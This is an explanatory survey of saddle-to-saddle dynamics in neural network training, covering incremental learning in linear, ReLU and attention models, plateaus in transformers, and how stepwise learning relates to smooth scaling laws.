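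In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari described two ways to embed a narrow network in a wider one. One adds a silent unit, and the other copies a unit's input weights and divides its output weight between the two copies. Zhang and colleagues added further constructions for ReLU and linear units. In their simulations, training visits the points produced by adding silent units and by the new constructions, but not those produced by dividing a unit's output weight between copies.

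### Regions that training does not leave

Suppose the second unit starts with exactly twice the weights of the first. Its slopes are then also twice as large, so the ratio stays at 2 under gradient flow. The network behaves like a one-unit network for ever and never fits both examples. A region like this, which gradient flow cannot leave, is called an invariant manifold. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow preserves the following relations:

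| Type of unit | Relation between the weights |
|---|---|
| Any | Two units have equal weights |
| Output is zero when its input weights are zero | One unit has only zero weights |
| ReLU | One unit's weights are a positive multiple of another's |
| Linear | One unit's weights are a weighted sum of the others' |

Each independent relation removes one unit from the network's effective width, which is the number of units a narrower network would need to compute the same function. A simpler network is one with a smaller effective width. This means a lower rank in a linear network, fewer kinks (the lines along which the output bends) in a ReLU network, fewer kernels in a convolutional network, and fewer heads in an attention model.

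Inside a region of effective width one, gradient flow can run from the saddle at zero to a one-unit solution. If a small disturbance then breaks one of the relations, gradient flow continues to a two-unit solution.

### From one saddle to the next

Random starting weights almost never lie exactly in such a region, but training can pass close to one. In the two-unit example, suppose one unit has a negative output weight and points along the second input, while the other has a positive output weight and points along the first. All weights start at about 10⁻⁶. While the weights are tiny, each unit grows exponentially at a rate equal to the length of the input it points along, which is 2.24 for the second input and 1.12 for the first.

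The faster unit reaches ordinary size at about time 6.2 and the slower one at 12.4. At time 6.2 the slower unit's weights are still only about 0.001, so the network is close to the region where that unit outputs zero. The network approaches the saddle with loss 0.5 and stays near it until the slower unit grows. When Zhang and colleagues trained 50 ReLU units on these two examples, all the units with visibly nonzero weights pointed in one direction during the plateau and in two directions at the end.

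Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, had already proved that training follows this kind of path for any number of perpendicular inputs of equal length, starting from small balanced weights. At first the units change direction but stay small. Some units with positive output weights turn towards the sum of the positively labelled inputs, each weighted by its label, and some with negative output weights do the same for the negatively labelled inputs. The units aligned with the sign that has the larger sum of squared labels then grow and fit all the examples of that sign, while the other units stay small. After a plateau, the units aligned with the other sign grow and fit the remaining examples. In the limit as the initial weights approach zero, the trained network has only two effective units, however many examples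 it fits, and its weights have the smallest sum of squares of any perfect fit.

The theorem requires at least one unit that has a positive output weight and responds to every positively labelled input at the start, and another that has a negative output weight and responds to every negatively labelled input. With ten positively labelled inputs, a random unit meets the first condition with probability 1/2,048, so the required width grows exponentially with the number of examples. Perpendicular inputs are also unusual in real data, and there can't be more of them than input dimensions.

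### Strengths in the data or luck at the start

Training passes near a sequence of saddles only if some components grow long before others. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms that can cause this.

Linear networks learn incrementally because the modes differ in strength. As in matrix factorisation, the tiny weights of all units grow fastest along the strongest mode, so the weight matrices become nearly rank one.

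In networks with quadratic units, the cause is the different starting weights of the units. A quadratic unit contributes v(u·x)², so it multiplies three weights together, and a head start matters as much as it does for a component of an order-three tensor. In the simplest case, dv/dt = v², the solution is

v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t)

If two quadratic units start at 0.01 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is at 0.038. If both start 100 times smaller, the second is at only 0.0004 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth at a common rate, the second would be at 0.8 in both cases. One quadratic unit therefore grows large while the other is still small, even when the data give no component an advantage.

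The two mechanisms produce different weight patterns. With linear units, each mode is spread across the units, which gives low-rank weight matrices. Quadratic units become large one at a time, which leaves a few large units and many near zero. Engineers can remove the near-zero units with little effect on the output.

For other activation functions, the first term of the Taylor series around zero indicates what happens early in training. The function z·tanh(z) is close to z² for small z, and in simulations, networks with this activation learned one unit at a time. Tanh itself is nearly linear near zero, so a tanh network first develops rank-one weights. But tanh(2u·x) is not a multiple of tanh(u·x), so two tanh units with proportional weights do not act as one unit. Nothing then directs training to the one-unit saddle, so Zhang and colleagues do not expect tanh networks to move from saddle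 to saddle in general.

### Predictions and tests

The distinction leads to different predictions for linear networks and for quadratic ones, which include a simplified form of attention called linear attention:

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Hardly any effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Strengths closer together | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Strengths all equal | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |
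| Larger random start | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

Under the equation dv/dt = v², adding units typically shortens both the wait before the first unit takes off and the gap before the second does. Suppose the starting values come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Among ten units, the two largest are typically near 0.015 and 0.010, so they take off at about times 65 and 100. Among 100 units, the two largest are near 0.025 and 0.021, and take off at about 40 and 47. In a linear network, by contrast, extra units merely share the same modes.

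Zhang and colleagues confirmed these predictions in simulations with three components whose strengths followed a power law. The results also explain why plateaus appeared in their earlier study of linear attention with Aaditya Singh even when the strengths that were supposed to determine the plateaus' length were equal, a question that study had left open.

They also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The second plateau was longer for pairs harder to distinguish. In the linear network, the strength that governs this plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, but only 1.38 for 3 and 5. Each drop in the loss coincided with the growth of one singular value in the first layer. The test used real images, but it was an easy one, with two outputs and starting weights of about 10⁻⁶.

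A more surprising prediction concerns linear networks that start with large, low-rank weights plus a small perturbation. These weights are close to an invariant region but far from any saddle. In the simulation, the loss fell exponentially at first, with no initial plateau, and then went through the usual plateaus and drops. When the starting rank equalled the target's rank, the loss fell exponentially throughout, but the network still learned low-rank features, so an exponential loss curve is not sufficient evidence of lazy training.

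Connections that let a signal bypass some layers shorten the delay before a network learns. In a four-layer network where a connection skips two layers, the skipped weights can stay near zero while the other two layers learn, so the network trains about as fast as a two-layer one.

### Where the proofs stop

The theorems about inherited stationary points and invariant regions hold for deep networks and any data. The two results about growth apply only to two-layer models with weights near zero, and use equations that drop the higher-order terms. Zhang and colleagues say that the argument connecting these results into a full path is heuristic. They have not determined how close to an invariant region the weights must be to reach the next saddle before drifting away. The extension of the growth mechanisms to ReLU units and deep networks is a conjecture supported by simulations.

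In diagonal linear networks, the current saddle alone does not determine the next one, because each coordinate keeps the progress it made at earlier saddles. The theory also does not identify which saddle of a given effective width comes next. For example, a linear network with ten modes has 45 different rank-two functions at which training could stall.

Proofs of the whole path exist only for special models, such as diagonal networks, the two-layer linear networks of Martin and colleagues, and the ReLU networks of Boursier and colleagues.

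### Dormant units that become active in turn

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe the same kind of training as an algorithm for two-layer networks. At any moment a unit is either dormant, with tiny weights, or active. All units begin dormant, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Hold the active units fixed and compute the remaining error.
2. Let each dormant unit turn towards the direction in which its output best matches that error. The better the match, called the unit's utility, the faster the unit grows.
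3. When a dormant unit reaches size one, make it active.
4. Train all the active units together until the loss stops falling, then return to step 1.

Dormant units keep their size and direction from one round to the next. A unit becomes active once its accumulated utility reaches a threshold. This threshold depends on the unit's starting size in the same way that take-off times do in deep linear networks. The algorithm predicts the timing and size of each drop in the loss, while Zhang and colleagues explain why gradient descent should behave this way.

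Kunin and colleagues proved that the algorithm gives the correct path for diagonal linear networks as the initialisation shrinks to zero. For linear networks, the algorithm reproduces Greedy Low-Rank Learning, and they conjecture explicit formulas for the times and loss levels when the inputs are correlated. Their simulations fit the formulas well.

But the formulas assume that training finds the best fit of each rank, and it doesn't always. In the earlier two-layer example with unequal input variances, the mode that ends at strength 1 rises first and reduces the loss from 3.5 to 2. The best rank-one fit instead uses the mode that ends at strength 2 and has a loss of 1.5.

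The algorithm also covers quadratic networks that learn modular addition. Kunin and colleagues represent each number by a shifted copy of one fixed pattern and prove that a dormant unit's utility is greatest when its weights form a wave at the strongest frequency in that pattern. If enough units for one frequency become active together, the network learns the frequencies from strongest to weakest. With 20 numbers and frequencies of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the predicted loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero, and the loss in training followed this sequence closely. In the tensor model of modular addition, all frequencies had equal strength, so the order was random.

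### Stages in linear attention

An attention head uses key and query weights to compute how strongly two items in a sequence are related, and value weights to determine what information to pass on. Standard attention turns these strengths into proportions with softmax, a nonlinear function that linear attention leaves out.

Theorists often train linear attention on regression problems. Each sequence contains N examples (xₙ, yₙ) that follow a new linear rule y = β·x, and a final input x without its y. The model has to infer the rule from the examples, which is a simple case of in-context learning. If each head has one key vector k, one query vector q and one value weight v, the prediction is the sum over heads of

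v Σₙ yₙ (xₙ·k)(q·x)

When k and q point in the same direction, the head estimates the rule's slope in that direction from the examples and applies it to the new input. The head is a product of three small quantities, so it stays small for a long time and then grows abruptly.

The heads tend to turn towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, the first principal component. After one head has learned this direction, the remaining heads turn towards the direction with the next largest variance. Suppose there are 32 examples and the inputs have variances 3 and 1 along two directions. Kunin and colleagues' formula gives a loss that falls from 2 to 0.60 when the first head becomes active and to 0.17 after the second. Some loss remains because this model cannot adjust to the particular inputs in each sequence. Ordinary least squares would predict these noiseless examples perfectly.

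The wait for a direction with variance λ is at least proportional to 1/(λ²r), where r is the size of the largest dormant head. If the heads start equally small, a direction with variance 1 would take about nine times as long as one with variance 3. The formula gives only a lower bound because it leaves out the time the heads take to turn.

The steps depend on how the model represents each head and on the training method. If the key and query weights are merged into one matrix, one head can represent the whole solution, so training encounters no saddles after the one at zero. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that linear attention learns all its heads at the same time under spectral gradient flow, which gives every singular direction of an update the same size.

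When attention trains together with other layers, its key and query weights can grow later than the other weights. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a model in which two other weight matrices leave the saddle at zero first and become nearly rank one. The key and query weights stay tiny throughout this stage because the terms that would make them grow vanish near zero.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

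Near zero, a deep tanh network behaves almost like a deep linear one, but a ReLU network does not, because the ReLU function has a kink at zero. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) instead use the fact that doubling all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network without bias terms multiplies its output by 2^L. This lets them analyse the direction of the weights separately from their size. The tiny weights first turn towards an escape direction, along which they can grow without turning further, at a speed that depends on the direction.

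Their main theorem describes the fastest one, in which the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix exceeds all the others by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). Deeper layers are therefore closer to rank one, and the ReLU has less effect in them. But the factor grows slowly. Ignoring constants, it is 2 in layer 16 and 10 in layer 10,000.

The early layers can have a rank above one. In one example, eight points lie evenly around a circle, with labels alternating between 1 and −1. For a three-layer network, the fastest escape direction with only rank-one layers has a speed of 0.414, while a direction with a rank-two first layer has a speed of 0.5. Wider networks found the faster direction more often.

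This example also shows that the bound is weak. It restricts the singular values only from about layer 81c² onwards, where c depends on the data and the escape speed. If the speed stayed at 0.5 in deeper networks, c would be about 38, and the restriction would start at roughly layer 115,000.

The evidence for ordinary depths comes from experiments. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST and saw two plateaus. After the first escape, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. A second dominant value appeared towards the end of training.

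The theorem also does not prove that training takes the fastest direction. Finding that direction is NP-hard even in shallow networks, so a network might need exponentially many units to do it reliably. For the later saddles, Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which the whole function can pass, grows in steps. They also suggest that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small starting weights to learn in clear stages, because the plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four.

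## Evidence from larger networks, and why total loss can look smooth

Large image networks and transformers are too complicated to analyse with the equations of the simple models, so the evidence that they also learn incrementally comes mostly from experiments. Several of these experiments accompany a solved model of a simpler case, and comparing the two shows how much of the result the theory explains.

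### Self-supervised networks add one dimension at a time

Self-supervised learning trains a network on data without labels. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins and colleagues, 2023) studies methods in which the network turns each image into a list of d numbers, its embedding. Two random crops of the same image should get similar embeddings, while the d numbers should describe different things. The Barlow Twins loss expresses both aims as the squared distance between the identity matrix and C, the d-by-d matrix of correlations between the embeddings of the two crops.

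Simon and colleagues solved the case of a linear network with a single weight matrix W. If Γ holds the correlations between the raw pixels of the two crops, then C = WΓWᵀ. Because W appears twice, the loss itself supplies the product of weights, and one layer is enough for learning in steps. From a start aligned with the eigenvectors of Γ, each eigenvalue λ of C follows

dλ/dt = 8γλ(1 − λ)

where γ is the matching eigenvalue of Γ. This is the logistic equation again, except that γ sets only the speed. Every λ ends at 1, so every mode lowers the loss by the same amount. If γ is 3 for one mode and 1 for another, and both start at λ = 0.000001, they are half-way at times 0.58 and 1.73, and the loss goes from 2 to 1 to 0.

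Any d eigenvectors with positive γ can give a perfect fit, but training from very small initial weights selects the d with the largest γ. Simon and colleagues derived this informally for initial weights that are not aligned, and conjectured that it can be proved. A simulation with crops of 500 photographs, ten embedding dimensions and initial weights of about 10⁻⁷ agreed closely with the formulas.

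They then trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on the STL-10 collection of photographs, with Barlow Twins and two other losses, SimCLR and VICReg. In one set of runs, they multiplied the usual starting weights by about 0.1 and lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight update). The embeddings gained one dimension at a time, in clear steps. But the researchers had tuned the starting scale to make the steps clear without slowing training too much, so these runs don't show how common such steps are.

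With standard starting weights and learning rates, the eigenvalues still split into those that had grown and those that had not, with few in between. Under Barlow Twins and VICReg, they seemed to cross the gap a few at a time. The first attempts with a fourth method, BYOL, showed no steps.

The solved model also predicts which features the network should learn, but less accurately. It covers infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime, whose features stay fixed. Predictions based on the ResNet's features at the start of training fitted poorly, while those based on its features after training captured a little over half of the space spanned by a 50-dimensional embedding.

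Since the theory predicts steps even in lazy training, steps in the embeddings are not evidence that the hidden layers move from saddle to saddle. The hidden layers of the ResNets did gain dimensions when the embeddings did, but the theory doesn't cover hidden layers.

### Low-rank changes in transformers

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory of diagonal networks to a simplified transformer. If the key and query matrices of an attention head are diagonal, the head depends on them only through their entry-by-entry product. The same holds for the value and output matrices, which carry information out of the head. The whole transformer is then a smooth nonlinear function of the products uᵢvᵢ of paired diagonal entries.

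Near a saddle, these products grow as they do in a diagonal linear network. By the theorem, each stage lasts on the order of ln(1/α), where α is the initialisation scale, and at most one new product becomes active at the end of it. Each stage therefore raises the rank of either the key–query product or the value–output product by at most one, in only one head of one layer.

The proof assumes that only one coordinate activates at a time and that each stage ends at a strict local minimum for the active weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked the second assumption on a single diagonal attention head by adding noise to its active weights during plateaus. Training quickly brought the weights back.

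Their experiments with practical transformers depart from nearly every condition of the theorem:

| | Theorem | Practical transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | Diagonal | Full |
| Layers that train | Attention only | All |
| Starting weights | Vanishing | Default size |
| Training method | Gradient flow | Mostly Adam |
| Loss | Finite best weights at each stage | Cross-entropy |

Adam is a common optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and text prediction, can keep falling as the weights grow without limit, so the weights may never converge to the minimum that the theorem requires.

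Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103). Default starting weights already have high rank, so they measured the stable rank of the change in the key–query product since initialisation. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank of the change rose gradually during training and stayed small compared with that of the initial matrix. On CIFAR-10, smaller starting weights gave changes of lower rank and made the one-by-one growth in rank easier to see.

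The dependence on the starting scale agrees with the theory. The gradual rise in stable rank is weaker evidence, because a low-rank change doesn't require a saddle. Bhandarkar and Hanin calculated that even a single gradient step from weights of ordinary size adds a rank-one change to a network's feature kernel. A gradual rise also doesn't show that training paused between directions.

### Plateaus at the loss of a simpler predictor

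Artificial sequences allow a stricter test, because the loss of every simpler strategy can be calculated. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, used sequences in which each token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens. Every sequence follows its own random rule, so the transformer must infer it from the sequence itself. A k-gram estimator does this by finding earlier places where the last k − 1 tokens occurred and counting what came next. For k = 1, it counts how often each token appears. When the true rule was a 4-gram, the test loss levelled off at the losses of the 1-gram, 2-gram and 3-gram estimators before reaching that of the 4-gram estimator.

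An example shows why training would stall at these solutions. Suppose that the token after b is x with probability 0.9 if a came before b and 0.1 if c did, and that both cases are equally common. A network that uses only b predicts 0.5, which is 0.4 too low in the first case and 0.4 too high in the second. A small change in the weights that shifts both predictions equally lowers the loss in one case as much as it raises it in the other, to first order, so the slope of the loss in that direction is zero. Only a change that separates the two cases can lower the loss.

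Varre and colleagues turned this into a general condition. If a network predicts correctly given the last few tokens, and the effect of every small weight change also depends only on those tokens and on the rule behind the sequence, then the gradient is zero. They constructed k-gram solutions in a simplified two-layer attention model and showed that these meet the condition in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. Long sequences make the counts exact, and large weights remove attention from all other positions. The result explains why training slows down at a k-gram solution, but it does not prove that training reaches one.

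In another task, a transformer learns signals in stages, from strongest to weakest. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) trains a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to predict a token that depends on the previous 12 positions. These positions form three groups of four, of which the first influences the token most and the third least. Initially, all heads attend equally to every position. By step 60, all three attend mainly to the first group. By step 300, one has moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attends to a different group.

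Yüksel and colleagues also compared the network's predictions with those of transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 positions, which is a stricter test than comparing loss values. The full network's predictions came close to those of each restricted transformer in turn. Smaller starting attention weights slowed learning in a simplified version of the model. When the attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the network learned only the first group. Identical heads correspond to the invariant region of equal weights in the general theory. The spare heads here are near-copies of one another, whereas the spare units in the simulations of Zhang and colleagues were silent at the saddles that training visited.

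The stages also depended on how much the groups differed in strength. When each group was 1.5 times as influential as the next, there were three distinct stages. At a ratio of 1.3 the stages overlapped, and with equal groups the network learned one group first and then the other two together. Small data sets reduced the number of stages. With 600 training sequences, attention settled on the first two groups and gave little weight to the third.

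Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, moved closer to language by training GPT-2-style transformers to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar. In this grammar, a root symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of these expands again, and after three rounds the result is a string of tokens. Parley tested the transformers on 27-token sentences, in which every symbol expands into three. Only one training sentence in 8,192 had this structure.

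Simple formulas predict the loss at two of the plateaus. With eight symbols per level, and a quarter of all possible pairs and triples allowed by the grammar, the first plateau should be at about 1.75 ln 2, or 1.21. At this stage the network uses the two tokens before the last, but can't distinguish between cases where all three belong to one threefold expansion and cases where the last two form a pair. Once it can, the loss should fall to ln 2, or 0.69. The measured curves levelled off near these values. Later plateaus correspond to learning the grammar's rules to greater depth.

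Parley then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the grammar's hidden symbols from the network's activations. Each symbol became readable at the stage that required it. To leave the first plateau, for example, the network had to recognise the group of three tokens before the final one.

This ties each plateau to a specific simpler solution, but the plateaus may be long for a different reason than in the simple models. Deeper rules leave weaker correlations in the data, so a network needs more examples to detect them. Each step uses new sentences, so seeing more examples takes more steps. The checkpoints for the first and last stages were 1,024 and 2,097,152 steps into training, and part of that delay could come from the difficulty of detecting a weak signal among random fluctuations.

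### A saddle with a slight tilt

The flatness that Varre and colleagues found is exact only for infinitely long sequences. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) calculated the slope that remains when sequences are finite. Their two-layer transformers predict sequences in which each item is one of ten states and depends only on the item before it. The loss plateaus while the network predicts from the overall frequency of each state, then drops abruptly when the network begins to use pairs of neighbouring states.

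The drop comes from an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and copies what followed them. In a reduced model, two numbers control the circuit. δ measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β measures how strongly the second layer uses this information to find matches. Each helps little without the other, so a rough calculation gives an improvement proportional to βδ, which produces the same saddle as in the two-weight model.

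For sequences of length N, however, Gibson and colleagues found small slopes that separately favour a positive δ and a positive β. The slope for δ is proportional to 1/N and the slope for β to ln(N)/N. Both δ and β therefore grow linearly with time on the plateau, and the wait is proportional to N/ln N. Quadrupling the sequence length from 256 to 1,024 should make the wait about 3.2 times as long.

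Experiments supported both predictions. When resampling the second-to-last state removed the direct push on δ, β still grew linearly with time, but δ grew only quadratically. The predicted relation between waiting time and sequence length held in the reduced model and in a transformer without its first feedforward block. More complex optimisers and position encodings introduced effects that the theory doesn't capture.

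A tilt of this kind changes how a plateau depends on the starting weights. Near the saddle of the two-weight model with s = 1, equal weights x follow dx/dt = x. Adding a constant push of 0.001 gives these times to reach x = 1, ignoring the slowdown at the end:

| Starting weight | No push | Push of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 6.9 |

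Once the starting weight is much smaller than the push, shrinking it further no longer lengthens the plateau. The usual formula would therefore fail here, even though the loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly.

Gibson and colleagues also found that the network next learns whichever solution develops faster. If the training data came from fewer than about 94 different rules, the network memorised them instead of forming an induction head. Near this threshold, some runs formed the head early and others still had not formed it after 50,000 steps, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Slowing only the induction head's growth roughly doubled the threshold.

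### A plateau that noise prolongs

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple reading of plateaus. In its task, each six-character string has K possible four-character answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is correct. A network that ignores the selector can do no better than guess among the K answers, which gives a loss of ln K, or 3.0 for K = 20.

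A four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights reached this loss within a few hundred steps. The loss stayed there for thousands of steps, then dropped to nearly zero. The length of the plateau depended on the size of the data set. With 10,000 examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it lasted about 3,950 steps.

More noise made the plateau longer. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened it from 2,100 steps to 7,550, whereas under gradient flow the number of steps should have fallen by a factor of 6.7. With a batch of 32 examples instead of 128, the network needed 1.8 times as many examples in total.

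Sahasrabudhe tested seven candidate mechanisms, and the experiments contradicted six. For example, noise did not help the network over a barrier, and the network did not learn the strings one by one. Halfway through the wait, it had learned none of 200 sampled strings, and later it learned nearly all of them within a fairly narrow window. The test of the seventh mechanism, that curvature increases with K, was inconclusive. Sahasrabudhe's preferred explanation is that noise acts as a force holding the weights near the flat solution, but he leaves direct tests of this to future work.

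For K = 20, the network was nonetheless at a saddle by the usual definition, since the curvature on the plateau was about 2.8 in the steepest direction and −0.005 in the direction of escape. The selector also began to affect the outputs about halfway through the plateau. But the weights did not move as they would under gradient flow. Successive weight changes were almost perpendicular, as in a random walk, and lined up only when the loss began to fall.

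Sahasrabudhe tested a variant of the task with two selectors, where the loss should have fallen in steps if the network resolved one level of ambiguity at a time. With five groups of four answers, the loss stayed at ln 20 and then fell directly to nearly zero, with no intermediate plateau.

Most of these results come from one random seed per setting, and the waiting time varied greatly between seeds. Averaged over three seeds per setting, the wait for K = 20 rose from 5,750 to 30,300 steps as the learning rate increased from 0.002 to 0.003. For K = 5, the average wait showed no consistent trend between learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01. The effect of noise is therefore clearer for the larger data sets than for the smallest one.

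### How to recognise saddle-to-saddle dynamics

A plateau alone can come from a saddle, a gentle slope, a weak signal or noise. Three further measurements would make the case much stronger:

- **Small gradients.** The gradient over all the data should be close to zero on the plateau, with negative curvature in at least one direction. A flat loss curve is not enough, because training with large steps can oscillate at a nearly constant loss.
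- **A low-complexity solution.** On the plateau, the network should compute what a simpler network could, such as a map of lower rank or a prediction from fewer tokens. Comparing outputs is better than comparing losses, since different functions can have the same loss.
- **The predicted dependence on initialisation.** Shrinking the starting weights should lengthen the wait logarithmically if two layers start small, and as a power if more do. It should also separate the steps more clearly.

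The third test is the most specific to the theory, but Adam complicates it because a small gradient no longer means a small step. A network can therefore leave a flat region sooner than it would under gradient flow.

Sahasrabudhe's transformer has a saddle and a simple solution on the plateau, but the experiments did not vary the initialisation scale. Simon et al. and Boix-Adserà et al. did vary it in large networks, but they compared the clarity of the steps or the rank of the changes and did not test a formula for the waiting times. Yüksel et al. come closer to such a test. In a one-layer model, they found matching predictions at each stage and slower learning when the weights started smaller.

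### Many steps, one smooth curve

Large language models usually show a smooth decrease in total loss, which seems to speak against learning in steps. The two are compatible if the model has many components to learn, as in the high-dimensional limit that Martin and colleagues studied. Suppose a two-layer linear network has modes of strength k^(−a) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, all starting at the same tiny u₀. Mode k is half-way at a time of about Tk^a, where T = ½ ln(1/u₀), if we ignore the small effect of the strength inside the logarithm. By time t, the network has therefore learned the first n modes, with

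n = (t/T)^(1/a)

The remaining loss is half the sum of the squared strengths of all later modes. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

½ Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ k^(−2a) ≈ n^(1−2a)/(2(2a − 1))

This requires a > ½, since otherwise the sum is infinite. Inserting n gives

L(t) ≈ (t/T)^(−(2a−1)/a)/(2(2a − 1))

The loss falls as a power of time, with exponent −0.67 for a = 0.75, −1 for a = 1 and −1.5 for a = 2. The exponents are the same for deeper networks whose modes start at the same size, because their take-off times are also proportional to 1/s.

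For a = 1, the individual steps soon become too small to see:

| Modes learned | Remaining loss | Share removed by the latest mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.822 | – |
| 1 | 0.322 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.048 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1% |

The rises also begin to overlap, because mode k takes about 2.2k units of time to rise and the next mode follows only about T later. For u₀ = 10⁻⁶, T is 6.9, so the plateaus disappear from about the third mode onwards. Even with u₀ = 10⁻¹², they last only until about the sixth mode. Each mode still follows its own S-curve, but the separate steps are no longer visible in the total loss.

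A smooth power law is compatible with hidden steps but is not evidence for them, because plain regression can produce the same exponent without steps. Suppose the regression errors start at the same sizes, k^(−a), and the inputs vary less along later directions, so that error k decays exponentially at rate k^(−a). By time t, the errors with k^a well below t have nearly vanished and the rest have hardly changed. The loss then falls with exponent −(2a − 1)/a, although no error plateaus before it decays.

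### Models in which skills emerge

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to skills that appear suddenly. Its data set mixes many small tasks. Each input contains a task label and a string of 32 bits, and the network must report whether three bits specific to that task contain an even or odd number of ones. Task k appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is now a property of the data.

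Their simplified model has the correct function for each task built in and learns only that function's strength, which is a product of two weights. Each strength follows the logistic equation at a rate proportional to the task's frequency, and the task's contribution to the loss is proportional to the same frequency. If contributions fall as k^(−c) and learning times grow as k^d, the loss falls as t^(−(c − 1)/d). Here c and d are both α + 1, so the exponent is −α/(α + 1). For linear modes, c was 2a and d was a.

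With α = 0.6, the exponent is −0.375, and ten times as much training divides the loss by about 2.4. Nam and colleagues also derived a law for model size. When training time and data are plentiful, the loss falls as the number of built-in functions to the power −α, because a smaller model lacks more of the rarer skills. For α between 0 and 1, these exponents are in the range of the small exponents measured in large-scale experiments.

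The paper compared the simplified model with a two-layer network of 1,000 hidden units trained on five tasks. A real network has to learn which bits matter, so the paper corrected for this with one constant, fitted to a network trained on a single task. The network learned about 22 times more slowly than the simplified model. With this correction, the formula predicted when the network would learn each of the five skills, and a similar comparison worked for a transformer. Five tasks are too few to test the power law, which the paper checked against simulations of the simplified model.

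*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) studies the same combination of abrupt learning and smooth scaling in nonlinear two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

Applying these results to language models requires further assumptions. In the parity data, the tasks are separate and equally difficult, and their frequencies follow a power law by design, so one constant can correct the timing of every skill. Skills in text share parts and build on one another, and their difficulty may not depend on how common they are. The theory also provides no method for dividing language into skills and no reason for their frequencies to follow a particular law. Without an independent way to identify the skills, we cannot tell from a fitted exponent whether learning happened in many hidden steps or gradually, as in plain regression.

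Measurements of particular abilities are more informative than the total loss. Varre and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who linked a sudden improvement in in-context learning to the formation of induction heads, and Nguyen (2024), who found that language models follow simple n-gram patterns before more complex ones. This order agrees with the experiments on artificial sequences, but both an order of learning and a smooth loss can arise without saddles.
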